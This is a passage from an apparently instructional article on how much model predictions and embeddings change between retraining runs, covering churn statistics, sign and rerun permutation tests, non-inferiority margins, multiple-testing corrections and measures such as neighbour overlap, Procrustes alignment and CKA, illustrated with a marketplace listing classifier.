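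| Classifier and data | Error rate | Churn between reruns |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-14, CIFAR-10 | 10.0% | 10.7% |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 8.3% | 8.0% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 28.1% | 20.7% |
| Small network, MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.86% | 0.56% |

The theorem predicts churn well for the two CIFAR-10 classifiers but overestimates it by roughly a third to a half for the others. A team can use it to estimate the order of magnitude, but it doesn't replace a rerun.

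### Lucky seeds

After the longest training, Jordan's networks averaged 94.42% accuracy, but a few exceeded 95%. To see whether these were better models, Jordan split the test set into two halves of 5,000 images each. The network with the highest score on the first half was no better than average on the second half. The top quarter of runs on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points.

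Most of the variation in accuracy therefore came from which test images a run happened to get right. Jordan estimated how much the runs differed in underlying quality by subtracting the variance that independent errors would produce from the observed variance. The remainder corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.033 points. If a team trained ten such models and released the one with the best test score, that model would be almost no more accurate on new data than a typical run, despite its higher reported score.

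The first of two exceptions is unstable fine-tuning. Jordan fine-tuned BERT-base and BERT-large 1,000 times each on the paraphrase task MRPC. The standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 points for BERT-base and 2.24 for BERT-large, and the same subtraction reduced these to 0.21 and 2.08. Some seeds really produced better BERT-large models, so in that case it makes sense to train several and choose the best on validation data.

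The other exception is test data that differs from the training data. Jordan trained 1,000 classifiers on ImageNet and estimated how much their underlying accuracy varied on several test sets. The standard deviation was 0.034 points on the usual validation images but 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains sketches of the same classes. With that much variation, a typical group of 50 runs would include two whose accuracy on sketches differed by more than a point. Marketplace encoders that perform equally well on familiar listings might also differ on a new kind of product.

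### Do embeddings repeat from run to run?

Comparing the raw vectors of two runs reveals little about how much they differ, because each run can orient its embedding space differently. Neighbour overlap, the share of an item's k nearest neighbours that two embedding spaces have in common, avoids this problem because rotation does not affect it.

Researchers first noticed that embeddings were unstable in models that assign one vector to each word. In *Word Embeddings*, Rettenmeier (2020) trained more than 10,000 such models on Wikipedia text in seven languages, using word2vec, GloVe and fastText. Like earlier studies, the paper found that running the same method twice on the same text could give very different results.

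This instability led to a dispute in linguistics. Hamilton and colleagues compared word embeddings trained on texts from different periods and concluded that rarer words change meaning faster. Dubossarsky and colleagues replied that the pattern was an artefact of unstable embeddings. Rettenmeier reduced the noise by aligning and averaging the embeddings from several runs, and still found the pattern.

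*Context Staircase* (2026) shows that runs can differ in ways that rotation alone could not produce. It examines networks trained from very small initial weights, with the same data and settings but ten different seeds. The patterns of cosine similarity between the embeddings of tokens (the words or word pieces that a language model processes) differed visibly from seed to seed.

The benchmark scores of modern text encoders can still be very stable between runs. Uemura, Zhang and Adelani (2025), in *AfriMTEB and AfriE5*, fine-tuned a multilingual encoder for African languages and tested it on twelve tasks in up to nine languages. Their main model averaged 63.7, compared with 62.0 before fine-tuning. Three more runs with different seeds averaged between 63.5 and 63.6. Scores on individual tasks varied more across these three seeds, but by no more than 0.6 points. Scores on the search task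 ranged from 77.6 to 77.8.

Other recent encoders behave similarly. *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026) reports on adapters, which are small add-on modules, for two sizes of Qwen3-VL-Embedding, a model that embeds text and images. Retraining them with a second seed changed the average scores by 0.09 and 0.06 points. *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* (2026) reports results for two search encoders, each trained with three seeds. The runs reached their best scores at different times, but the final scores were similar except in one training variant, which was less consistent.

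The scores were stable partly because all the AfriE5 runs started from the same pre-trained encoder, so the seed affected less than it would in training from scratch, and partly because the scores are averages, in which gains and losses on individual queries cancel. Uemura and colleagues' seed comparison reports only task scores, so it doesn't show how many search results changed.

*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) found that language models fine-tuned with different seeds varied significantly in both average scores and individual predictions on GLUE and the harder SuperGLUE tasks.

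Comparable measurements for modern text encoders are scarce. To find out how many neighbours or search results change between reruns, a team will probably have to rerun the training at least once and compare the result with the original model on its own reference set.

### The noise floor depends on the task

Even with the same type of model and training method, the noise floor can vary a lot between datasets. In Xie and colleagues' reruns of BERT-base, the negative flip rate was nearly five times as high on RTE as on QQP. The noise floor also varies with model size. In Summers and Dinneen's experiments on CIFAR-10, average churn between reruns was 20.1% for a 6-layer ResNet, 10.7% for a 14-layer one and 4.8% for an 18-layer one. Averaging the predictions of several 14-layer networks reduced churn to 6.9% with two and 2.0% with twenty.

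Published error bars usually describe sampling error, which is how much a score would change with different test items. They often leave out the variation between training runs. *Generative Embedding Benchmark* (2026), which measures how much information survives in an embedding, reports one score as 21.96, with an interval from 19.37 to 24.57. It warns that the interval covers only the choice of test items, and that retraining its decoder with another seed could produce a score outside it.

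Training noise can be as large as sampling error. *From transcription to semantic corpus analysis* (2026) retrained an encoder for ancient texts with three seeds and tested it on the Latin work *De Trinitate*. The share of queries whose first result was correct had a standard deviation of 2.9 percentage points across seeds and a sampling error of about ±2.5 points. By comparison, AfriE5's average changed by a tenth of a point.

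Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, found even more training noise when they fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter language model to reason in Greek. They had spent weeks comparing training data and methods before they trained one configuration three times with different seeds:

| Seed | Overall score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
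| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The best and worst runs differed by 7.7 points, more than any effect of data or method the researchers had measured. This difference invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos put the sampling error of their 1,000-item test at ±3.4 points and describe the training variation as roughly twice as large. If ±3.4 is the usual 95% margin, the standard deviation from sampling is about 1.7 points, compared with 4.4 across the three seeds. The 4.4 is only a rough estimate because it comes from three runs, and its 95% interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points.

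Unlike Jordan's, the errors in this experiment were not independent. The model trained with seed 43 often left out the line that the scoring program reads, so a single change in behaviour affected many answers. In another comparison, changing the seed reduced the share of true statements that a model classified as true from 84.7% to 17.3%.

Other properties of the same three models hardly differed. All three reasoned in Greek, and the median length of their reasoning ranged from 132 to 152 words. The similar lengths are stronger evidence of stability than the shared language, because the share of Greek was already at its maximum, while length could have varied more. A noise floor measured for accuracy therefore cannot be used for length, format or search results.

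Safety scores can also depend on the seed. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two language models on two harmless sets of instructions, with five seeds for each combination. They gave the models 440 unsafe requests and measured the share that each model fulfilled. This share varied most for a small Llama model after four passes through the data, ranging from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds.

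That range also reflects chance in the answers themselves, because the models chose their words partly at random. If chance acted independently on each of the 440 requests, the independent-errors formula would give a standard deviation of at most 0.02 for an average near 0.78, so five models would typically span less than 0.05. The observed span of 0.09 suggests that some seeds produced models that were more harmful overall. This evidence is not conclusive, because the span was the widest among 20 combinations of model, data and training length.

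## How can a real change be told from run-to-run noise?

Suppose the marketplace adds a month of new listings to its training data, retrains the encoder and the classifier, and compares the new version with the deployed one on 10,000 labelled listings. The new version corrects 340 of the deployed version's errors (positive flips) and makes 300 new ones (negative flips).

The team might want to know whether the new data caused this change, in which case other models trained on that data should show it too. This is the recipe question, with "recipe" meaning the training data and settings. The team might instead have the model question, which is whether this particular new model behaves differently from the deployed one. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) make the same distinction between a training procedure and an "artifact", meaning one model the procedure produced,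 and warn that conclusions about the artifact may not hold for the procedure.

If a different seed would have undone a flip, the flip is noise when evaluating the training recipe but a real change when evaluating the deployed model. The company deploys one model trained with one seed, and a seller whose legal listing is blocked by that model is still harmed even if a rerun might have allowed it. A team that wants to predict what users will notice should therefore not subtract the noise floor from the negative flip rate.

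### Is the new model more accurate than the deployed one?

A classifier normally gives the same output for the same input, so the 640 flips show that the two versions behave differently. The team needs statistics only to generalise to listings outside the test set. If the 10,000 listings are a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the negative flip rate is 2.7% to 3.3%.

To find out which version is more accurate overall, the team can apply a sign test to the flips, also known as McNemar's test. The test ignores the 9,360 listings that both versions got right or both got wrong. If the versions are equally accurate, each remaining listing is as likely to be a positive flip as a negative one, so the flips should behave like tosses of a fair coin. With c positive and b negative flips:

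z = (c − b) / √(c + b) = (340 − 300) / √640 ≈ 1.58

A fair coin would give 340 or more heads in 640 tosses about 6% of the time. That narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold, which would take 342 positive flips to meet. A two-sided test, which also counts equally lopsided results in the other direction, gives 12%.

A paired test is much more sensitive than comparing the two accuracies as if they came from separate test sets. At about 90% accuracy, pairing reduces the standard error of the difference from 0.42 percentage points to 0.25. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) estimates that ignoring the pairing overstates the standard error by a factor of about 2.2 for a typical language model that gets half its answers right and flips on a tenth of them.

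Cormier and colleagues calculated how many of the differing predictions must be improvements for a two-class classifier to pass a one-sided test at the 5% level. The last column converts their win–loss ratios into the true share of improvements an update needs for a 95% chance of passing.

| Differing predictions | Improvements needed | Share needed in the sample | True share for a 95% chance of passing |
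|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 90% | 96.3% |
| 100 | 59 | 59% | 66.4% |
| 1,000 | 527 | 52.7% | 55.2% |
| 10,000 | 5,083 | 50.8% | 51.6% |

Unnecessary churn makes a gain harder to detect. A net gain of 40 listings gives z = 6.3 with 40 flips, all positive, but only z = 1.58 with 640 flips. In the earlier example of a rise from 90% to 91% accuracy, Cormier and colleagues say that 10 differing predictions would need labels in the best case and almost 1,000 in the worst.

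The sign test detects only differences in accuracy. With 3,000 positive and 3,000 negative flips, z would be zero even though the results for more than half of the listings had changed. Kübler and colleagues found a milder case when they tested compressed versions of an eight-billion-parameter Llama language model, which store some of the model's numbers at lower precision. One compressed version flipped on 8.71% of about 25,000 test items without losing accuracy. Another flipped on 9.03% and lost 0.79 points of accuracy. Chance alone would produce a loss that large about twice in 100,000 tests.

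Kübler and colleagues conclude that the share of flips is a poor criterion for whether a model has got worse. This is right for average accuracy, but a model with balanced flips can still cause problems for software or people that rely on individual answers. A team therefore needs both the sign test and the negative flip rate.

The coin-toss reasoning also assumes that flips are independent, which fails when test items are related. In *Beyond Point Estimates*, Hong, Lim and Bae (2026) studied grouped data, such as repeated measurements from one patient, and found that ignoring the groups makes the estimated error too small. Their method sums the results within each group and estimates the error from those totals. Suppose the marketplace's 640 flips come from 160 sellers with four near-identical listings each, and each seller's four listings flip the same way. The evidence then amounts to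 85 sellers against 75, and z falls from 1.58 to 0.79.

### Did the new data or recipe cause the change?

A sign test between two models can't show whether a change in the training recipe caused the difference, however small its p-value, because it doesn't account for how much results vary between reruns. In Kirouane and Petrocheilos's fine-tuning runs, two models that differed only in the seed scored 76.2 and 68.7 on 1,000 items. These scores are averages over three kinds of task, but if they were simple accuracies, z would be at least 3.2, even if the models had no errors in common. The sign test would correctly find one model better than the other, but a team that had also changed the data between the two runs would have wrongly attributed the difference to the data.

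Comparison with same-recipe reruns avoids this mistake:

1. Train m reruns of the deployed model with the old data and settings and new seeds.
2. Compare each rerun with the deployed model, for example by its negative flip rate.
3. Compare the candidate (the model trained with the new recipe) with the deployed model in the same way.
4. Count the reruns whose result is at least as high as the candidate's. If there are b of them, the p-value is (b + 1) / (m + 1).

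If the new recipe makes no difference, the candidate is in effect one more rerun, and it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of m + 1 models. The chance that it comes out highest is therefore 1/(m + 1), which is also the smallest p-value the test can give:

| Reruns | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.10 |
| 19 | 0.05 |
| 99 | 0.01 |

Suppose three reruns have negative flip rates of 2.1%, 2.4% and 2.6% against the deployed model. The candidate's rate of 3.0% is the highest of the four, but it would be the highest a quarter of the time even if the new data had no effect.

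In *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, Phipson and Smyth (2010) explain why b/m, the share of reruns that match or exceed the candidate, should not be used as the p-value in tests that compare one observed result with m random ones. When no random result reaches the observed one, b/m is zero, as if the result could never occur by chance, and the test raises false alarms more often than its stated rate.

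Comparing every model with the deployed one also accounts for lucky seeds. If the company chose the deployed model for its high test score, most reruns will score slightly lower and show more negative than positive flips. The candidate is at the same disadvantage, so the ranking is still fair. But if the team trains five candidates and compares only the best with the reruns, each rerun must also be the best of five for the ranking to be fair.

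Nineteen reruns of an encoder may cost too much, but the team can get the same p-value with fewer runs by dividing them between the two recipes. Training three models with each recipe takes only five runs besides the candidate. There are 20 ways to choose three of the six models, so if the recipe makes no difference, the chance that the three models from the new recipe rank highest is 1 in 20, or 0.05.

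Kirouane and Petrocheilos used this kind of replication to test the one accuracy effect that survived their seed experiment, a 6.9-point difference associated with a second phase of training. The difference is smaller than the 7.7-point gap between their best and worst seeds, but it held across 15 independently trained models (p = 0.0008 in a test that shuffles the labels in this way).

Reaching 0.05 in principle does not mean that a test is likely to detect a real effect. The number of seeds per recipe needed for a 90% chance of detecting a difference Δ is roughly

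n = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation between reruns. With their estimate of σ = 4.4 points, Kirouane and Petrocheilos would have needed about 11 seeds per recipe to detect a difference of 6.3 points and about 40 for 3.2 points. Even these figures are very uncertain, since the ends of the 95% interval for σ, 2.3 and 27.7, give anything from 3 to about 400 seeds for the larger difference.

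Pairing can make such comparisons more sensitive. Sellam and colleagues trained 25 BERT models with different seeds and measured how strongly each model's errors in resolving pronouns correlated with the gender balance of occupations. The correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. They then trained each model further on text with the gendered pronouns swapped, and the range became 0.0 to 0.4. The two ranges overlap, but the correlation fell by an average of 0.162 between each model and its own later version (p = 0.001). The marketplace could do the same by fine-tuning several pre-trained encoders on both the old and the new data.

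Ranking reruns on one test set ignores the chance involved in choosing the test items. Sellam and colleagues developed the Multi-Bootstrap to account for this as well as the variation between seeds. It repeatedly samples both seeds and test items at random, with replacement, and recalculates the difference each time. They used it to compare the further-trained models with 25 others trained on swapped text from the start. The p-value was 0.132 with both sources resampled, 0.053 with only the test items resampled, and 0.005 with only the seeds resampled. A researcher who resampled only the seeds would have reported a strong effect that the fuller analysis does not support.

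### When the new recipe is simply new data

If the marketplace retrains every month, the recipe question can mean either whether changing the data had any effect or whether this month's data is unusual. Reruns on last month's data can answer the first question but not the second, because any fresh sample from an unchanged market would also alter some predictions.

Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, measured this variation on nine chemistry datasets. They drew random samples with replacement from each training set, trained a classifier on each sample, and compared the classifiers in pairs. Accuracy differed by 1.3–4.2 points on average, but the classifiers disagreed on 8.0–21.8% of test items.

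Averaging several networks trained on the same sample with different seeds did not consistently reduce the disagreement, but averaging networks trained on five different samples reduced it by 40–54% on every dataset. Rerunning training with new seeds would therefore not capture the variation caused by the choice of training data.

The training sets had only 304 to 4,658 examples, and each sample contained only about 63% of the distinct examples available, so the rates would probably be lower for a large marketplace. The team can still use the method to test whether this month's listings are unusual, by training the comparison models on different random samples of earlier months, each as large as the new dataset.

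### Cheaper estimates of the noise

All the shortcuts replace training runs with assumptions. One is to assume that rerun results follow a normal distribution. Three reruns can then give a p-value below 0.05, but only if the candidate's result is at least 3.4 standard deviations above their mean. In the example with flip rates of 2.1%, 2.4% and 2.6%, the candidate's 3.0% is only 2.5 standard deviations above. The assumption can also be false. Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe their runs as two similar results and a collapse, which looks more like an occasional failure than normally distributed variation.

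Another shortcut is to estimate run-to-run noise from checkpoints saved during training, without training more models. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) measured how much a language model's score varied over the last few checkpoints of a single run. They compared this with the variation across ten models with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between checkpoints also tended to vary more between reruns, with R² values (the share of variance in one measure that the other accounts for) of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order.

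These correlations justify using checkpoints to find out which benchmarks are noisy, but not to estimate how much reruns would differ. R² would be just as high if reruns always varied twice as much as checkpoints. The study also concerns benchmark scores, not individual predictions.

A team can also repeat only the last stage of training, such as fine-tuning, starting each run from the same pre-trained encoder. This gives the right noise floor if both model versions start from that encoder. If the update includes new pre-training, the reruns miss the noise from pre-training, and the team may mistake a chance difference for an effect of the new recipe.

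### Models with random outputs

Some models can give different answers to the same input. This seldom matters for an encoder, but it does for a language model that writes answers from search results, because its output is usually partly random. Even with randomness turned off, small rounding differences can change an answer. When Kübler and colleagues reran the same Llama model, or ran it with different software or hardware, 1.3–2.8% of test items flipped.

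When a model's answers vary from run to run, a single changed answer doesn't prove that its underlying behaviour has changed, even on that question. The usual remedy is to ask each question several times. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) found that in paired comparisons of language models, randomness in the answers typically added more noise than the choice of questions. Averaging over repeated answers can therefore make a comparison much more sensitive without adding questions.

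Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, used repeated answers to look for changes on individual items. The method adapts the Reliable Change Index, which clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient's score has changed by more than measurement error. Cacioli gave 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each to two pairs of language models: Llama 3 and 3.1, and Qwen 2.5 and 3. For each item, the index is

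RCI = (new share correct − old share correct) / S

where S is the standard error of the difference. A value above 1.96 counts as a reliable improvement, and one below −1.96 as a reliable deterioration. S was 0.085 for the Llama pair and 0.055 for the Qwen pair, so the share of correct answers had to change by at least 0.167 or 0.107. As ten answers give shares in steps of 0.1, a change of two answers was enough for both pairs.

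By this standard, 28% of the 2,000 items changed between the Qwen versions (306 improved and 254 got worse), although accuracy rose by only 2.8 points.

The method's weakness is that it uses one value of S for every item in a pair. If a model answers an item correctly with probability p, the variance of its share of correct answers over ten independent answers is p(1 − p)/10. For an item with p = 0.5 in both versions, the standard error of the difference is √(0.025 + 0.025) = 0.22, so the usual margin is about 0.44. With a threshold of two answers (0.2), such an item would count as reliably changed about half the time even if the two versions were identical. At p = 0.9, this would still happen about a quarter of the time.

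S is small because most items hardly vary. Qwen 2.5 got the same 953 of the 2,000 items wrong in all ten runs and the same 763 right, and these items lower the average error. Cacioli reports that even more changes counted as reliable when S was calculated separately by difficulty, and concludes that the single value is conservative. But the binomial calculation shows that the single value is far too lenient for items of medium difficulty.

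The broad finding for Qwen holds despite this criticism. Half of the 560 changed items shifted by at least 0.9, for example from never right to right nine times out of ten. Random answers alone could hardly produce shifts that large. The exact number of changed items is much less certain.

Cacioli also ran a permutation test, which randomly swapped the old and new version labels 1,000 times. In 95% of the shuffles, no more than 299 Qwen items counted as improved. The 306 observed improvements exceeded this threshold, but the 254 deteriorations did not.

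The deteriorations may still be real despite this result. Tossing a fair coin for each of the 560 changed items would produce almost exactly the same threshold, so the shuffling seems to have altered only the direction of changes, not their number. If so, it works like a sign test, and the smaller of the two groups, improvements or deteriorations, can never pass. To test whether there was more change than random answers produce, one could collect ten more answers from the old version and count the "reliable changes" between its two sets of answers.

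The share of changed items also depends on which items are counted. Cacioli also reports results without the items that both versions always got right or both always got wrong. Excluding them raises the Qwen share from 28% to 86%, but it removes many of the items that had stayed the same. It also means that any remaining item the old version always got wrong must have improved.

The Llama results are not a sound basis for conclusions because the counts disagree. The percentages for all 2,000 items imply 426 reliable changes, but the percentages for the 952 items left after exclusions imply 591, even though removing items cannot add changes.

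### Showing that a new version is no worse

A non-significant difference doesn't show that two versions are equally good. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) points out that such a result is also what a test with too little data would give. The marketplace might have seen the same flip rates on a much smaller test set:

| Test listings | Positive flips | Negative flips | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
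|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 17 | 15 | +0.4 points | −1.8 to +2.6 |
| 10,000 | 340 | 300 | +0.4 points | −0.1 to +0.9 |

Neither difference is statistically significant. The larger test rules out any loss much above 0.1 points, but the smaller one does not rule out a loss of 1.8 points.

To show that a new version is acceptable, the team sets a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss it is willing to accept. With a margin of 0.5 points, the new version passes if the whole confidence interval lies above −0.5, which it does on the 10,000 listings but not on the 500. Equivalence is stricter and requires the whole interval to lie between −0.5 and +0.5. Neither result shows equivalence, because the new version might be 0.9 points better.

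The team has to choose the margin before seeing the results, or it could pick one that the candidate happens to meet. It is best to base the margin on the consequences of errors. If moderators can handle 500 extra mistakes a day among 100,000 new listings, the margin is 0.5 percentage points. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), which evaluates models that make decisions, uses a margin of 2 points and recommends a smaller one where a wrong action is much worse than a human review. It also notes that 2 points is the smallest margin its paired comparisons can establish. That limit comes from the test data, and a 2-point loss could still do harm.

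*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* suggests tying the margin to a service agreement or a known noise floor. A noise floor is a sensible reference for the recipe question. For the model question, it shows how large a loss retraining usually causes, but that loss may still be more than users should have to accept.

A small margin requires a lot of data. If two versions are equally accurate and 6.4% of listings flip, the marketplace needs about 27,000 listings for a 90% chance of passing with a margin of 0.5 points. But it would have to label only the 1,700 or so that flipped. Halving the flip rate would halve the number of listings needed.

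*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of language models, had more than 11,000 paired trials, so even a trivial difference would be statistically significant. It therefore reports the smallest equivalence margin that its data support. The same method gives a margin of 0.82 points for the marketplace's 10,000 listings (the observed difference of 0.4 plus 1.645 standard errors). This avoids choosing a margin in advance, but someone still has to decide whether a difference of 0.82 points matters.

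A margin for accuracy does not limit negative flips. The new version passes with a margin of 0.5 points although it gets 3% of all listings wrong that the old version got right. If those regressions matter in themselves, the team can set a separate maximum for the negative flip rate and require the upper end of the rate's confidence interval, here 3.3%, to stay below that maximum.

Small losses can also accumulate over many releases. If each version is 0.4 points less accurate than the one before, every release could pass a test that allows a loss of 0.5 points, yet accuracy would fall by 4 points after ten releases. Drug-trial researchers call this bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for diagnostic software. Each proposed update lowered either sensitivity (the share of sick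 people the software classifies correctly) or specificity (the same share for healthy people) and raised the other by half as much. The measure that was lowered alternated from one update to the next.

When the policy compared each update only with the latest approved version, both measures ended up significantly worse than at the start. Policies that compared each update with every previously approved version limited the decline. If updates are compared only with the original version, later updates can lose all the improvement made since then. The policy that did this performed worst in a simulation where the proposed models alternately improved and declined.

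### Testing many tasks and subgroups

A team that tests 20 product categories separately at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰) if nothing has got worse and the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each category would need a p-value below 0.0025 to be flagged.

Correcting for multiple tests makes real regressions in small groups harder to detect. If ten prohibited listings flip, nine negative flips are enough for significance in a single test at the 5% level, but all ten would have to be negative after the correction. The rerun test would need at least 399 reruns to produce a p-value as low as the corrected threshold of 0.0025.

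Kübler and colleagues propose three ways to combine the results of many tasks into one test for lost accuracy:

- The pooled test adds up the flips from all tasks and applies a single sign test. It works best when the loss is spread across tasks, but large tasks dominate the result.
- The max-drop test takes the task with the most significant loss and compares it with the largest loss that coin tosses would produce across all the tasks. It works best when only one task has got worse.
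- Fisher's method adds up the logarithms of the tasks' p-values, and its sensitivity lies between those of the other two.

The choice of test can change whether a drop counts as statistically significant. One compressed Llama model lost 0.11 points overall, and the pooled test gave a p-value of 0.21. The max-drop test and Fisher's method gave 0.014 and 0.013, which suggests that the loss was concentrated in part of the test suite. Raising an alarm when any of the three p-values is below 0.05 increases the chance of a false alarm to at most 15%.

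The max-drop idea also works with reruns. For the candidate and each rerun, the team can find the category with the most significant increase in errors, then rank these worst cases. Because this is a single test, 19 reruns are again enough for a p-value of 0.05, however many categories there are.

If a release has to pass a non-inferiority test in every category, the team doesn't need a correction for multiple tests to guard against approving a bad version. A version that is unacceptable in one category could pass that category's test only by chance, and the test already limits that risk. But with 20 categories, a good version has 20 chances to fail. The team can reduce that risk by using more data, or by setting margins only for the categories where a regression would do serious harm.

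False alarms also build up when a team tests one candidate after another on the same listings. Cormier and colleagues warn that some apparent improvements will then be due to chance. Fresh listings give a fair test of a surprising result, whether a gain in the overall score or a loss in one category.

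## How can two embedding spaces be compared directly?

The marketplace can embed the same listings with the old and new encoders and compare the vectors before testing any downstream system. After a full retraining, however, comparing each listing's old and new vectors by subtraction or cosine similarity is usually misleading, because each training run can orient its embedding space differently.

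The loss does not fix the orientation of an embedding space, and the initial weights usually don't either, because they are drawn from a random distribution with no preferred direction. When they are drawn this way, rotating a layer's outputs does not change the distribution of possible training paths, according to *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019). *From Charts to Atlas* (2023) cites experiments by Moschella and colleagues in which the effect of randomness in training was often a transformation that preserves angles.

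### When the raw cosine is still useful

If the new encoder is lightly fine-tuned from the old one, it starts with the old weights and therefore the old orientation. A short training run with small steps may hardly change that orientation, in which case the raw cosine mostly reflects real movement.

A high raw cosine is good evidence of stability whatever the encoder's history. If no vector turns by more than θ degrees, the angle between any two items changes by at most 2θ. But this limit is only tight when the cosine is very high. As Klabunde and colleagues point out, a cosine of 0.95 still corresponds to an angle of 18 degrees, so the angle between two listings could change by up to 36 degrees. A low raw cosine is ambiguous, since either a harmless rotation or a real rearrangement could cause it.

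Raw differences also matter when a downstream system keeps its old weights. A linear classifier's score for a listing changes by w·(x̃ − x), where w is its weight vector and x and x̃ are the listing's old and new embeddings. The measures below are mostly unaffected by rotations, so they suit systems that the company will retrain or re-index, but not a frozen classifier.

### Neighbour overlap and alignment on six listings

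Let X be a table with one row for each of n reference items and one column for each of the old encoder's d coordinates. X̃ is the same table for the new encoder, with the items in the same order. If Nₖ(i) and Ñₖ(i) are item i's k nearest neighbours in the old and new spaces, usually by cosine similarity, the average neighbour overlap is

neighbour overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |Nₖ(i) ∩ Ñₖ(i)| / k

Some researchers instead use the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct neighbours across both lists. If the lists share half their neighbours, the overlap is 0.5 but the Jaccard similarity is 0.33.

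Procrustes alignment finds the rotation or reflection Q that minimises ‖XQ − X̃‖, where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The solution comes from the singular value decomposition, which factors any matrix into a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation. If XᵀX̃ = AΛBᵀ is that decomposition, then Q = ABᵀ, and the remaining distance is given by

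(Procrustes distance)² = ‖X‖² + ‖X̃‖² − 2 × (sum of the singular values in Λ)

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) first centre the data and scale each table to a norm of 1, which puts the squared distance between 0 and 2. Leszczynski and colleagues instead use semantic displacement, the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between each item's aligned old vector and its new one.

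Suppose six listings have two-dimensional embeddings of length 1, so an angle specifies each one. The new encoder rotates five of them by 90 degrees and the sixth, the watering can, by 150 degrees.

| Listing | Old direction | New direction | Two nearest before | Two nearest after | Overlap | Cosine after alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hose | 0° | 90° | sprinkler, can | sprinkler, can | 1 | 0.99 |
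| Sprinkler | 10° | 100° | hose, can | hose, can | 1 | 0.99 |
| Watering can | 25° | 175° | sprinkler, hose | toy car, puzzle | 0 | 0.63 |
| Toy car | 120° | 210° | puzzle, doll | puzzle, can | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Puzzle | 135° | 225° | toy car, doll | toy car, doll | 1 | 0.99 |
| Doll | 160° | 250° | puzzle, toy car | puzzle, toy car | 1 | 0.99 |

The mean neighbour overlap is 4.5/6 = 0.75, so listings kept three quarters of their nearest neighbours on average, although the mean raw cosine of −0.14 would suggest that the update preserved nothing. The hose keeps both its neighbours even though the can is now 85 degrees away instead of 25, because every other listing is even farther away.

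Five of the six items turned by 90 degrees, but the best alignment is a rotation by 98.9 degrees because it also has to fit the watering can. This leaves each of the five with an error of 8.9 degrees, although they did not move relative to one another. The mean cosine after alignment is 0.93, so the semantic displacement is 0.07. Alignment therefore spreads part of one item's movement over all the others, although a single listing would have little effect among thousands.

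### Comparing all the dot products

Another way to avoid the problem of coordinates is to compare relationships within each space. The matrix XXᵀ contains the dot product of every pair of items, and rotation does not change it. The pairwise inner product (PIP) loss is the size of the difference between the two matrices:

PIP loss = ‖XXᵀ − X̃X̃ᵀ‖

*On the Dimensionality of Word Embedding* (2018) proposed this loss as a way to judge how many dimensions word embeddings need. The loss is zero if the two spaces differ only by a rotation or reflection, but it increases if every vector is doubled or items are added to the reference set. For vectors of length 1, dividing the loss by n gives the root-mean-square change in cosine over all pairs. In the example, the loss is 2.79, so this change is 2.79/6 = 0.47.

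Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the same kind of matrices but disregards their overall scale. After subtracting the mean from each column of X and X̃, linear CKA is

CKA = ‖X̃ᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖X̃ᵀX̃‖)

CKA equals the cosine between the two dot-product matrices, each written out as one long vector. Kornblith and colleagues' form uses only small matrices, with one row and column per coordinate. CKA is 1 for spaces that differ only by a rotation, a uniform scaling or an added constant vector. It is 0.84 for the six listings.

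CKA depends mostly on the directions in which the items vary most. Suppose an embedding has two perpendicular directions, one with ten times the variance of the other. If the lower-variance direction is deleted, CKA between the original and reduced embeddings is still √(100/101) = 0.995, but a classifier that relied only on the deleted direction would lose all its information.

CKA also depends on the sizes of the distances, while neighbour overlap depends only on their order. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that two spaces can pass a test based on neighbour overlap but fail one based on CKA if one space stretches long distances more than short ones but keeps their order. Search results would stay in the same order, but a system that merges listings whose similarity exceeds a fixed threshold could behave differently.

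### Comparing what a linear model could learn

Since a retrained linear model can compensate for a stretched axis, two embeddings can support the same set of possible scores even if their distances differ. To compare these sets, write the singular value decomposition of each table as X = USVᵀ and X̃ = ŨS̃Ṽᵀ. The columns of U are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and combining them gives every pattern of scores that a linear model without an intercept can produce on the reference items. The eigenspace overlap is

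‖UᵀŨ‖² / max(d, d̃)

where d̃ is the new encoder's number of coordinates. *On the Downstream Performance of Compressed Word Embeddings* (2019) introduced this score for choosing among compressed embeddings. It does not change under any invertible linear map, meaning one that another linear map can undo.

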